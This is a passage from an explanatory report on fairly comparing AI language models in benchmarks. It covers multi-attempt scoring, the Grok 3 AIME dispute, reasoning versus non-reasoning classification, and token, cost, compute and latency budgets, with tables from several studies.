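Using several attempts raises K2's score by 5.8 points, or 29 more problems solved out of 500. The Claude scores are Anthropic's own, so the methods for selecting among attempts may differ. Even so, the report's separate rows for the two kinds of score prevent the worst mistake, which is comparing K2's score on several attempts with Claude's on one. K2 trails Claude Sonnet 4 by 6.9 points on one attempt and 8.6 on several, but that mismatched comparison would show a gap of only 1.1.

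Both rows are labeled "Pass@1". This is defensible, because the system submits only one final answer in each case, and Ma and colleagues use the term in the same way. But "pass@1" can then describe either a single response or the best of many, and the reader has to tell which from the words "multi-attempt" in the row's name.

### The dispute over Grok 3

xAI released an early version of Grok 3 in February 2025. Its *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reported that the model's reasoning mode scored 93.3% on AIME 2025 using cons@64. According to Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy*, an OpenAI employee objected that xAI had compared this score with a single-attempt score for OpenAI's o3-mini.

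| Model | One attempt | Vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3, reasoning | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini, reasoning | 82.0% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 86.6% | Not reported |

On single attempts, o3-mini scored higher than both Grok models. Its voting score is missing, so these figures don't show which model would have scored highest with 64 attempts each. Voting added 16 points for Grok 3 and almost 9 for Grok 3 mini, and o3-mini would have needed fewer than 7 to match Grok 3's voting score.

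Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that the company had followed OpenAI's practice. He had a point about the format, since OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini announcements used bars with a shaded part for the score from a vote of 64 attempts. Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* that readers commonly missed what the shading meant.

Data Phoenix answered that OpenAI had used the two measures for a different purpose. OpenAI gave the advantage of voting to an older model, o1, and showed that o3-mini at high effort still beat it using only one attempt. xAI gave the advantage to its own new model. The reply is convincing, because a company's claim is stronger when the comparison puts the model it is promoting at a disadvantage, and weaker when the comparison favours that model.

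The objection concerns AIME 2025 and doesn't settle which model was better overall. DeepLearning.AI's *Grok 3 Scales Up* reports that Grok 3 mini, in its usual reasoning mode, beat o3-mini at high effort on AIME 2024, GPQA and LiveCodeBench. A report can easily omit that a score came from voting. The same article attributes Grok 3's highest scores to a large but "unspecified" amount of computation and doesn't mention voting.

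OpenAI labelled a similar pair of results more clearly two months later. *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* gives o4-mini's AIME 2025 score as 99.5% on one attempt and 100% by a vote across eight attempts, both with Python. It warns against comparing these results with those of models that had no tools.

### Products that work on several attempts at once

Some products now combine several attempts themselves, exploring multiple lines of reasoning in parallel before giving the user a single answer. Google describes Gemini's Deep Think mode this way, in a passage Willison quotes in *Deep Think in the Gemini app*. The mode generates many ideas at once and can revise or combine them, so it does more than count votes.

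Such a score is a true single-attempt result for the product, because the user doesn't have to choose between responses. But it isn't comparable with one response from an ordinary model, for the same reason that a best-of-n score isn't.

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, with results from July 2025, gives Deep Think its own column next to the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro. Deep Think scored 99.2% on AIME 2025, against 88.0% for the ordinary model, and 34.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, against 21.6%. Google compared both with the ordinary version of xAI's Grok 4, which scored 25.4% on Humanity's Last Exam. Grok 4 Heavy, xAI's version that uses several agents, scored 44.4% on that test, according to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'*. Grok 4 scored 38.6% with tools, so not all of the difference between 25.4% and 44.4% comes from running several agents.

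The 2026 tables follow the same pattern. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* compares the new version with three reasoning models and gives the effort level of each. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, Deep Think scored 84.6%, Claude Opus 4.6 68.8% at "max", and Gemini 3 Pro Preview 31.1% at "high". The 53.5-point gap between the two Gemini systems may not come from parallel thinking alone, since they appear from their names to use different versions of the underlying model.

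Readers who know the product can tell from the name "Deep Think" that the system did extra work, but not how much. Labels also lose detail when others repeat the results. For example, the table in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think for complex science and engineering* keeps the name Deep Think but drops the rivals' effort levels.

General leaderboards can leave out more detail. AI Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard ranks GPT-5.4 Pro (58.7%) and Muse Spark Contemplating (58.4%) in the same list as Claude Opus 4.7 (54.7%). According to its notes, all three used tools. But the only signs of a special mode are the words "Pro" and "Contemplating", which don't show whether the system combined several attempts, made one longer attempt, or did both.

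A graph can show how much a score depends on computation, which a table with only the final figure would hide. In a research post on mathematics, Google DeepMind (2026) plotted Deep Think's score on a set of doctoral-level exercises against the computation it used. The score started at 0% and ended at about 38%, with a rise to 30% and several falls on the way.

Outsiders may find it hard to check such scores. Epoch AI had to run the questions by hand for *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* because Deep Think was available only in the Gemini app. The app also let the model search the web and run code. An Avg@16 score on AIME would have required entering each of the 30 problems 16 times, and the result would still have measured Deep Think together with those tools.

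## Can reasoning and standard models still be told apart?

A developer who leaves reasoning models out of a table needs a rule for identifying them. The rule could be based on a model's training, the thinking switch in its programming interface, or the number of tokens it writes. In early 2025, these rules gave the same result for most models. For example, OpenAI had trained o1 to write a long chain of thought, and o1 had a separate thinking stage and wrote far more than GPT-4o. The cost of testing gives an idea of the gap. DeepLearning.AI's *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reports that Artificial Analysis spent about $5,200 on 12 reasoning models, or roughly $430 each, and about $2,400 on more than 80 others, or roughly $30 each.

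Higher prices per token explain part of that difference, and some models in the two groups already cost similar amounts to test. The small reasoning model o1-mini cost $141, and GPT-4o cost $109. Since then, developers have trained standard models on reasoning problems and given reasoning models several effort levels, and the rules now often classify the same model differently.

### Classifying by training

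R1 and DeepSeek-V3 are easy to tell apart by how they were trained. Both come from the same base model, but R1 had much more reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A rule based on training also classifies a model the same way whatever the question or settings, so R1 remains a reasoning model even when it answers "1+1" briefly.

Kimi K2 is harder to classify. The Kimi Team calls it a non-thinking model, and Artificial Analysis's *Kimi K2* page lists it as a non-reasoning model that responds directly. DeepLearning.AI's *Born To Be Agentic* adds that Moonshot didn't train K2 for chain-of-thought reasoning.

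But the report *Kimi K2* describes reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and logic puzzles, including Sudoku and the 24 game. The team also used programming-contest problems and real software tasks, which it graded by running tests. It kept only mathematics, science and logic problems of moderate difficulty, based on how often K2 solved them before this training.

The training method resembled the one DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. For each problem, the model wrote K responses, and the training then reduced this quantity:

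loss = (1/K) × Σ [rᵢ − r̄ − τ × log(π_new(yᵢ) / π_old(yᵢ))]²

rᵢ is the reward for response yᵢ, and r̄ is the average reward in the group. π_old and π_new are the probabilities of that response before and after the update, and τ is a constant that limits how much the model changes. The loss is smallest when τ times the logarithm equals rᵢ − r̄, so responses with above-average rewards become more likely. For example, if 4 of 16 responses earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25. With τ set to 1, the update pushes each successful response towards being 2.1 times as likely as before, and each failed response towards being 0.78 times as likely.

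K2's training differed from R1-Zero's mainly in controlling response length. Reinforcement learning tends to make responses longer, and the Kimi Team judged that outside reasoning tasks the benefit often didn't justify the extra length. The team set a token limit for each type of task, then cut off and penalised any response that exceeded it. If the limit for a mathematics problem were 8,000 tokens, R1-Zero's training would reward a correct solution of 9,000 tokens, while K2's would penalise it.

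K2 therefore learned to reason within a limit. It counts as a reasoning model if that means a model trained by reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, but not if it means one trained to write a long chain of thought, though the second definition needs a cutoff for "long". Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2-Thinking* (2025) describes the later reasoning version as a variant with the same architecture and number of weights, and notes that Moonshot's announcement mentions only post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text.

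Moonshot's label is defensible, because K2 has no separate thinking stage and its training discouraged long answers. But K2 may have had an advantage that the label doesn't show over the hybrids tested with thinking switched off. A hybrid may have learned to do its hard reasoning in the thinking stage, so turning that stage off removes the place where the reasoning would go. K2 learned to put its reasoning in the answer, which the team's rule allowed.

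Training is also hard for outsiders to check. Moonshot published its method, but most companies with closed models describe theirs only in outline. And the rule can't separate the two modes of a hybrid model, because its training is the same whether thinking is on or off.

### Classifying by the thinking switch

Hybrid models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3 let a tester turn thinking on or off. The tester can record that setting and classify each run as reasoning if thinking was on, or standard if it was off.

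*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* shows where the method becomes unreliable. Sai Sourabh Madur gave five models 100 moral scenarios, such as variations on the trolley problem, three times in each of two modes, "instant" and "thinking". The prompt asked for a verdict first, then two or three sentences of reasoning. The table gives the settings for each mode, the average thinking tokens per response in thinking mode, and the share of scenarios on which the model's majority verdict changed between modes.

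| Model | Instant | Thinking | Thinking tokens | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Thinking off | Budget of 1,024 tokens | 33 | 1% |
| GPT-5.5 | Effort "none" | Effort "medium" | 84 | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Level "minimal" | Level "low" | 532 | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Off | On | 912 | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Off | On | 2,639 | 9% |

Gemini 3 Flash has no setting that turns thinking off completely. It still uses a little thinking at "minimal", so its row compares some thinking with more thinking. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview can't be set even that low. A comparison limited to models with thinking off has to exclude both or make an exception, as Ant Group did when it allowed Gemini 2.5 Pro 128 thinking tokens. That is almost four times what Claude Sonnet 4.6 used on average in Madur's test with thinking on.

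The "on" setting varied even more, with Qwen3.5 using eighty times as many thinking tokens as Claude. Madur meant to use each company's lightest thinking setting but chose "medium" for GPT-5.5, which also has a "low". Even so, GPT-5.5 used less than a tenth as many thinking tokens as DeepSeek-V3.1. Claude averaged 33 thinking tokens, which is a sentence or two and probably less than the explanation in its answer. The standard deviation was 45 tokens, larger than the average, which suggests that many responses involved almost no thinking and a few involved much more.

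The two models that thought the most also changed the most verdicts, but this is weak evidence of a link. Even when the setting stayed the same, a model's three verdicts disagreed on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios, so chance could account for many of the changes. Gemini's figure might also be low because it was already thinking in "instant" mode.

Effort levels also complicate the distinction, because a model can run at high effort without a thinking stage. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA*, a ranking based on head-to-head comparisons of professional work, listed Claude Opus 4.7 twice, as "Adaptive Reasoning, Max Effort" with a rating of 1753 and as "Non-reasoning, High Effort" with 1677. The effort level in the second entry must control something other than a thinking stage, such as the length of the answer or how much work the model does with tools.

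These are Elo ratings, in which the gap between two entries predicts how often one beats the other:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−76/400)) = 61%

The reasoning entry should win about six comparisons in ten. The switch may explain only part of that lead, because the effort level also differed.

### When the model or a router decides

A thinking switch is most informative when the tester decides whether the model thinks. With adaptive thinking, the model decides this for each request. When Madur ran the experiment in April 2026, programmers turned on Claude's thinking by setting a token budget. Madur notes that Anthropic has since recommended adaptive thinking with an effort level instead. Because Claude models can then skip thinking on simple tasks, one run of a benchmark can contain both kinds of answer. The score is then a mixture:

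score = share answered directly × accuracy on those + share answered with thinking × accuracy on those

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions directly and gets 57 right, then thinks about the other 40 and gets 28 right. Its score is 85%, and neither "thinking" nor "non-thinking" describes the whole run. The model was right on 95% of the questions it answered directly and 70% of those it thought about, but comparing these rates doesn't show whether thinking helped, because the model probably thought about the harder questions.

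Routing produces a similar mixture with more than one model. A router, like the one in GPT-5, reads each request and passes it to one of several models. The weights can therefore change from one question to the next, whereas adaptive thinking uses the same weights throughout a test. To classify a routed run, a tester needs to know which model handled each question, or has to bypass the router and call one model directly.

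Users can't turn thinking off in some models, such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that Moonshot launched K3 in July 2026 with thinking always on and at its maximum. When Willison asked K3 for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle, about four-fifths of the tokens it generated (13,241 of 16,658) went to thinking. The rule that Moonshot applied to K2's rivals a year earlier would have excluded K3 from the comparison.

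### Classifying by tokens

The Kimi Team excluded thinking because of the extra computation it uses, which a token count measures more directly than whether thinking is switched on. Counting tokens also doesn't require knowing how a model was trained. On DeepSeek's contest problems, R1 wrote about twelve times as much as GPT-4o, so almost any token threshold would have separated them.

The method has become less reliable because standard models now write out their reasoning without being asked. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (McGinness and Baumgartner, 2025) measured this by testing three leading models from each of three dates on 300 true-or-false logic puzzles. Each puzzle needs one to three steps of deduction from statements that contradict real-world facts, with irrelevant statements mixed in. The "full reasoning" column gives the share of a model's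 correct answers that included every necessary step.

| Model | Date | Tokens, plain prompt | Full reasoning, plain prompt | Tokens, told to reason step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | December 2023 | 2 | 1% | 123 |
| Gemini | December 2023 | 3 | 0% | 288 |
| GPT-3 | December 2023 | 20 | 9% | 462 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | September 2024 | 88 | 60% | 271 |
| GPT-4o | September 2024 | 300 | 91% | 430 |
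| Claude Opus | September 2024 | 316 | 77% | 411 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 214 | 100% | 700 |
| o3 | June 2025 | 891 | 99% | 1,055 |
| DeepSeek R1 | June 2025 | 1,812 | 99% | 1,990 |

Under the plain prompt, the median output of the three models grew from 3 tokens in December 2023 to 300 in September 2024. The 2023 models usually wrote just "True" or "False". GPT-4o worked through the puzzle before answering, and telling it to reason step by step made little difference to its accuracy.

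McGinness and Baumgartner think hidden instructions from the companies probably caused most of the increase. They cite Llama, an open model without hidden instructions, which they say wrote only a few tokens. But Llama averaged 88 tokens, more than forty times GPT-4's average, and most of its correct answers included the full reasoning. Hidden instructions can't explain that, so training probably accounts for at least part of the change.

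Gemini 2.5 Pro's token count most likely covers only the visible answer and leaves out the thinking, which the model can't turn off. Every correct answer from Gemini included the full reasoning, which could easily fill the 214 tokens by itself. The count also more than tripled when the prompt asked for steps, while o3's rose by less than a fifth. If the counts are taken at face value, no cut-off in token count separates the 2024 models from the 2025 ones, because GPT-4o and Claude Opus both wrote more than Gemini.

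Without Gemini, the reasoning models did write more, but the gap was small. Under the plain prompt, o3 wrote about three times as many tokens as GPT-4o. When the prompt told GPT-4o to reason from the given facts to the conclusion, it wrote 706 tokens, compared with o3's 891. A token cut-off between the two models would therefore depend on the wording of the prompt.

Reasoning models can differ from each other by much more than that. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* compared 2025 versions of several models on trivial facts, mathematics and logic puzzles. On a 2023 AIME problem about apple trees, R1-0528, an updated version of R1, used an average of 3,104 thinking tokens, while GPT-OSS-120B used 268. That is a ratio of almost twelve, about the same as between R1 and GPT-4o.

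GPT-OSS-120B saved tokens by writing in clipped phrases, using little formatting and checking its result fewer times. The length of its responses also varied with the question. On the Monty Hall problem, a probability puzzle about a game show, it gave the known answer in a few sentences. When the researchers changed the puzzle so that the opposite answer was correct, it worked through the probabilities at length. A fixed cut-off could therefore classify the model as standard on the original puzzle and as reasoning on the changed version.

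### Do tokens measure computation?

Even an accurate token count can misjudge the computation behind an answer, because models differ in how many weights they use for each token. McGinness and Baumgartner checked a common approximation against a more exact calculation and found that it was within 10% in all their experiments:

computation ≈ 2 × weights used per token × total tokens

The total includes the prompt. Llama 3.1 405B uses all of its 405 billion weights for every token, and R1 uses 37 billion. Under the plain prompt, the exact calculation gives these results:

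| Model | Total tokens | Operations per puzzle | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 216 | 173 trillion | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1,928 | 148 trillion | 94.3% |

R1 processed about nine times as many tokens as the other model in this comparison but used 14% less computation. A developer who excluded R1 to keep computation equal would have removed the model that used less.

Tokens can also be hard to count accurately because many companies hide the full chain of thought. Nous Research therefore compared the number of characters each model returned with the number of tokens billed. Open models returned 3 to 3.4 characters per token, which is normal for ordinary text. OpenAI's models and most of the Claude models returned about 0.3, because users received only a summary of the thinking.

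Some companies report thinking tokens separately, but Nous Research found many of these figures unreliable. For Claude, the figure covered only a summary of the thinking, and for some other models it exceeded the total for the whole response. Madur describes the moral-judgement counts as billed tokens, which should avoid the problem. But if Anthropic's figure still covered only a summary in April 2026, Claude's 33 tokens would be too low and the eightyfold spread too large.

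### A kind of model, a mode or a point on a scale?

"Non-reasoning" still describes a kind of model when it refers to models with no thinking stage, such as Kimi K2 and Ling-1T. For hybrid models, it describes the mode with thinking turned off. Models that always think have no such mode, so testers can change only the amount of thinking.

Artificial Analysis has adapted by listing the same model separately for different reasoning settings. Its *Claude Opus 5 vs Kimi K3* counts Claude Opus 5, a single release, as five models, one for each effort level. In the autumn of 2026, Artificial Analysis added DeepSeek V4.1 Flash once as "Non-reasoning" and once as "High". It listed Mistral Large 4 under "Medium" and "High", although Mistral had promoted its predecessor, Mistral Large 3, by citing its rank among non-reasoning models.

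For most current models, the "reasoning" label can only describe a particular run. The amount of thinking varies by degree, and some models can't turn it off. Excluding models by label also doesn't limit computation. Under Moonshot's rule, K2 could write up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning in its answer, but a rival that thought for 33 tokens before answering would have been ineligible.

The rule for excluding models should therefore depend on why they are being excluded. The switch is a reasonable guide for someone who needs the answer to start quickly, because a separate thinking stage delays it. Someone who wants to limit computation needs token counts and the number of weights each model uses.

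Which models belong in K2's own table depends on the rule. If the rule is whether reasoning mode is switched on, the table stands as published. If it is whether a model was trained on reasoning problems, the four hybrids drop out, and K2 arguably should too. A token limit could produce a third list, but readers can't work it out from the table because it doesn't give the length of any model's answers.

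## Can models be compared at equal cost?

A developer who worries about unequal computation can keep every model in the comparison and record the resources each one uses to reach its score. A budget-matched comparison goes further and gives every model the same allowance of tokens, money, computation or time. The choice of budget matters because a model can use little of one resource and a lot of another.

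### Tokens

Token use is the easiest quantity to match, since a tester can usually set an output limit. But each model has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so two models can use different numbers of tokens to write the same paragraph. One solution, described in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology*, is to measure every model's speed in tokens counted by a single OpenAI tokenizer. This conversion requires the text itself, so outsiders can't apply it to hidden thinking.

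A token limit is also a poor guide to how many tokens a model uses. In *ReasonLab* (2026), a study of prompting methods for multiple-choice questions, models at medium effort averaged between 590 and 1,611 reasoning tokens per question, or 7% to 20% of their limit, which must have been about 8,000 tokens. Raising the limit would have changed little, and models with the same limit differed almost threefold in average use. A tester who wants to match models by tokens therefore needs each model's average use as well as its limit.

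### Money

The cost of an answer in money is roughly:

cost = prompt tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

This measure includes hidden thinking, because companies bill for it. It also avoids the tokenizer problem, because each model's price applies to its own tokens.

Comparing models by money can give very different results from comparing them by tokens. The Decoder's *Gemini Flash 2.5 becomes 150 times more expensive for reasoning tasks* reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash used 17 times as many tokens as Gemini 2.0 Flash on one set of tests. Google had also raised the price of a million output tokens from $0.40 to $3.50 when the model reasons, so the total bill was about 150 times as high. Lower token use can also partly offset a higher price. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it charged 2.5 times as much per token as for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Artificial Analysis'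 *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the cost per task rose by about 60%, because Astra used fewer tokens.

Prices depend on the seller as well as the model. Moonshot sold Kimi K2 Thinking through a slow service and a faster, more expensive one. Artificial Analysis calculated that running its test suite would cost $356 on the first and $1,172 on the second. K2 Thinking's rank in a comparison by cost could therefore depend on which service was used.

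Prices also go out of date. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. A cost comparison therefore needs a date, and after a year it may be a poor guide to what a buyer would pay.

### Computation

The approximation used earlier for Llama 3.1 405B and R1 also works as a budget:

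computation ≈ 2 × active parameters × generated tokens

Active parameters are the weights a model uses for each token (all of them, in a "dense" model). The factor of 2 is there because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition.

| | Model with few active parameters | Dense model |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 32 billion | 405 billion |
| Tokens generated | 8,000 | 1,000 |
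| Operations | 512 trillion | 810 trillion |

The first model generates eight times as many tokens but uses 37% less computation. It could generate about 12,700 tokens before using as much computation as the dense model. Adding a 1,000-token prompt to each raises the totals to 576 trillion and 1,620 trillion, which widens the gap.

The formula leaves out the computation that relates each new token to the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. McGinness and Baumgartner found the formula accurate to within 10%, but the texts in their calculations averaged fewer than 2,700 tokens. For Qwen3-1.7B, the small model described at the start, the omitted computation exceeds the computation done with the weights at about 16,000 tokens. The formula can therefore seriously underestimate the computation that long thinking requires, especially in small models.

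The formula also ignores memory. K2 Thinking has 32 billion active parameters, but the computers that run it must store all one trillion, which take up about 594 gigabytes. The formula gives the same result for the earlier Kimi K2, which has the same number of parameters but needed just over 1,000 gigabytes because Moonshot stored each one at higher precision.

Operation counts also leave out work done outside the model. McGinness and Baumgartner had Gemma 3, a model with 12 billion weights, translate their logic puzzles into formal statements for a solver program. The model used about 28 trillion operations per puzzle, a fifth of what R1 used, and the combined system answered 99.3% correctly, compared with 94.3% for R1. The solver added less than half a second on an ordinary processor, which is negligible, but the work of a long web search or simulation might not be.

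For most closed models, outsiders don't know the number of active parameters and can't use the formula at all.

### Waiting time

Waiting time has several definitions. Artificial Analysis distinguishes the time to the first token from the time to the first answer token, because a reasoning model that shows its thinking may start writing at once and still keep the user waiting for an answer. End-to-end time runs until the response is complete. AI Engineer (2025), in notes on a conference talk, gives a median of 4.7 seconds for GPT-4.1 and more than 40 seconds for the reasoning model o4-mini at high effort.

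These times depend on the hardware and on how many customers share it. K2 Thinking produced about 8 tokens per second on Moonshot's slow service and about 50 on its fast one. A 10,000-token response would take about 21 minutes on the slow service and just over 3 minutes on the fast one.

A comparison at equal waiting time favours parallel attempts more than a comparison at equal cost. If a system runs 16 attempts at once, the user waits only for the slowest, but the customer pays for all 16.

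### How to draw a cost curve

A curve of accuracy against cost shows how models rank at many budgets, not just one. To draw it, a tester runs each model at several effort levels or thinking budgets, then plots the average cost per question on the horizontal axis and the score on the vertical axis. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* has the figures for such a curve, with scores from the company's Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks.

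| Effort | Score | Output tokens, whole index | Minutes per task | Seconds to first answer token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 million | 3.1 | 3 |
| Medium | 52 | 18.2 million | 6.6 | 6 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 million | 8.0 | 37 |
| Extra high | 55 | 32.3 million | 9.4 | 97 |
| Max | 57 | 54.3 million | 19.2 | 200 |

The curve rises steeply and then flattens. Going from low to medium effort adds 9 points for 7.9 million more tokens, while going from high to max adds 2 points for 28.7 million more. The curve's shape also depends on what the horizontal axis measures. From medium to high effort, the time per task rises by about a fifth, but the wait for the first answer token is six times as long.

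The Pareto frontier is a useful line for comparing several models on one chart. A model is on the frontier if every model that beats it on score or cost does worse on the other. In September 2026, Astra at max effort tied with Claude Fable 5.1 at 53 points, but Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable cost $7.63, so Fable was off the frontier.

These charts often use a logarithmic cost axis, so the step from 3 cents to 30 cents is as wide as the step from 30 cents to $3. Willison describes a chart from August 2026 in which DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 50 at about 2.8 cents per task, while models with higher scores cost between 40 cents and $3. The logarithmic axis fits all of them on one chart, but a reader can easily mistake a tenfold difference in price for a small one.

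Results from different versions of a test shouldn't be plotted on the same curve. Astra at max effort scored 53 at $3.26 per task in September, but the company's later page lists 57 at $6.24, with the same price per token. The difference is probably due to a change in the index's tasks.

The shape of a curve also depends on how the model uses the extra budget. ARC Prize's *Which AI reasoning model is best* says an early version of o3 had one setting for effort and another for the number of samples. Varying each setting would produce a separate curve. A standard model without effort levels gives a single point, but a tester can extend it into a curve by sampling more answers and taking a vote. GPT-4o could make about 12 attempts at one of DeepSeek's contest problems with the tokens R1 used for one attempt.

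### Why the leader can change with the budget

A standard model starts its answer immediately, so it can finish within a small budget. A reasoning model may use up the same budget before it reaches an answer, but with a larger one it can check its work and try again. Its curve then starts below the standard model's, crosses it, and ends higher.

In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) tested this with four open models at seven output limits, from 64 to 4,096 tokens. The table compares a standard model, Llama 3.3 70B, with a reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. GSM8K is the set of school problems described earlier, and MATH-500 contains harder competition problems.

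| Benchmark | Output limit | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 256 | 62.4% | 48.6% |
| GSM8K | 512 | 76.6% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 | 1,024 | 63.3% | 48.2% |
| MATH-500 | 4,096 | 67.1% | 70.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 1,024 | 40.9% | 27.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 4,096 | 50.0% | 51.0% |

Llama's three leads in the table are statistically significant, but GPT-OSS's are not. The reversal is still clear on GSM8K, because GPT-OSS led every other model by at least 12 points at 1,024 tokens. On the other two benchmarks, the results show only that Llama lost its lead.

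Truncation explains much of this. At the highest token limit, the reasoning model Qwen3-32B still failed to finish 59.7% of its GPQA Diamond responses, while Llama 3.3 70B failed to finish 0.5%. At 512 tokens, the much smaller Llama 3 8B led on GPQA Diamond with 21.2%. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so Llama 3 8B led only because it finished more often than the other models.

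Guedes de Souza and Panisson also found that some correct answers became wrong at higher limits, even when they counted only completed responses. They attribute this to overthinking, but small variations in the hardware or software are a likelier cause. The tests used temperature 0, and a limit doesn't affect what a model writes before reaching it, so a response that finished under one limit should be the same under a higher one.

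Two models' score curves can also cross when plotted against tokens but not when plotted against computation. GPT-OSS 20B uses at most 20 billion weights per token, against Llama's 70 billion, so it can write at least 3.5 times as many tokens with the same computation. Giving GPT-OSS twice Llama's token limit would therefore still use less computation, and it would remove the large leads that Llama had at equal token limits on GSM8K and MATH-500. With limits of 512 tokens for GPT-OSS and 256 for Llama, GPT-OSS scores 79.2% on GSM8K and Llama scores 62.4%. With limits of 1,024 and 512 tokens, GPT-OSS scores 48.2% on MATH-500 and Llama scores 49.4%.

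### The NoThinking experiments

Models differ in their training, so a cleaner test runs one model in two modes with the same budget. Ma and colleagues did this in April 2025 with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. In one mode, they skipped the model's thinking by filling in that section themselves, a method they called NoThinking.

To match the token budgets, the researchers first ran NoThinking and recorded its average number of tokens, then ran the normal thinking mode with a limit slightly below that average. When a response reached the limit, they closed the thinking section and added the words "Final Answer:", which made the model answer at once. On programming problems, they opened a code block instead. An interrupted response could therefore still earn a point, which it couldn't if it were simply cut off.

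On AMC 2023, a contest with 40 problems, NoThinking scored 51.3% and thinking scored 28.9% when each used about 700 tokens. In single attempts, NoThinking generally stayed ahead up to about 3,000 tokens, and thinking scored higher at around 3,500. The exception was LiveCodeBench, where thinking did better even on a small token budget. Ma and colleagues suggest that skipping the thinking section saved few tokens on programming problems.

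More attempts helped NoThinking here too. At about 3,500 tokens per attempt, it overtook thinking once two attempts were allowed and one correct answer was enough. The gain was smaller when the system had to choose an answer.

| Benchmark | Tokens per attempt | Measure | Thinking | NoThinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 3,500 | At least one correct | 40.0% | 53.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 3,500 | Majority vote | 30.0% | 33.3% |
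| AMC 2023 | 2,400 | At least one correct | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| AMC 2023 | 2,400 | Majority vote | 77.5% | 77.5% |

NoThinking's 14-point lead on AIME 2025 shrinks to a single problem under majority voting, but NoThinking keeps its advantage when a program can check the answers. On MiniF2F, a set of formal proofs that Lean can verify, one full thinking attempt per problem solved 34.8% of the problems and used about 744,000 tokens in total. Several short NoThinking attempts per problem solved 36.4% and used about 190,000 tokens. If the attempts ran in parallel, the wait would also be shorter, because the longest NoThinking attempt averaged 1,200 tokens, compared with 7,767 for full thinking.

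The experiment shows that a reasoning model can waste a small token budget, but it doesn't show that brief thinking is useless. DeepSeek trained the model on long reasoning, and the model had no information about the 700-token limit. The 28.9% score is for thinking that was cut off partway, and a model that adjusted its reasoning to a short budget might do better. Token use was also matched only on average. NoThinking could write more on a hard problem and less on an easy one, while thinking had the same limit on each.

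Extra tokens can also be used to review drafts, rather than to reason longer or make more attempts. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) describes a small test on 15 difficult programming tasks. A single ordinary attempt solved 11 tasks with an average of 1,406 tokens. Longer reasoning solved 13 with 4,137 tokens, and a system in which a reviewer criticised each draft solved 14 with 2,643. The last two methods differ by only one task, so their ranking could easily change in another run, but the reviewer system used about a third fewer tokens.

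### How many tokens do models need?

Nous Research chose mostly questions that the models could answer and compared how many tokens they used. Open models generally used 1.5 to 4 times as many as closed ones. The gap was widest on five trivial questions, such as naming the capital of Australia. Mistral's Magistral models used up to 10 times as many tokens as the most efficient closed models on these questions, and about 3 times as many on mathematics.

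Those extra tokens often cancelled out the lower prices of open models on the trivial questions. On mathematics and logic puzzles, the models' token counts were closer, so the price per token mattered more. Nous Research also found that newer versions of closed models used fewer tokens than earlier ones, while newer DeepSeek and Qwen models used more. But it left out problems likely to need more than 30,000 tokens, so its results provide little evidence about the hardest questions, where long thinking can help most.

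*FlagEval Findings Report* (BAAI FlagEval Team, 2025) plots accuracy against tokens for about 30 reasoning and standard models. The team used tokens instead of prices because prices change, and ran each model four times on newly collected questions. The GPT-5 results show how much of the gain comes from the first increase in effort. Connections is a *New York Times* puzzle in which players sort 16 words into four groups.

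| GPT-5 effort | College courses | Connections | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 40.9% | 8.1% | 41.9% |
| Low | 69.5% | 88.7% | 69.1% |
| Medium | 76.2% | 93.5% | 74.3% |
| High | 75.6% | 94.4% | 74.3% |

*ReasonLab* found the same pattern, with scores rising sharply when reasoning is switched on and only slightly at higher settings. A table that listed only GPT-5's highest setting would greatly overstate the cost of getting a similar score from the model.

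More thinking didn't always help. On Connections, the standard version of Qwen3-235B-A22B from July 2025 solved 70.2%, while the reasoning version solved 50.8%. The same report introduced ROME, a benchmark of questions about images, on which thinking brought no notable gains. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest accuracy on ROME by a small margin, but the team judged that o4-mini and GPT-5 balanced accuracy and token use better.

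### The price of evaluation

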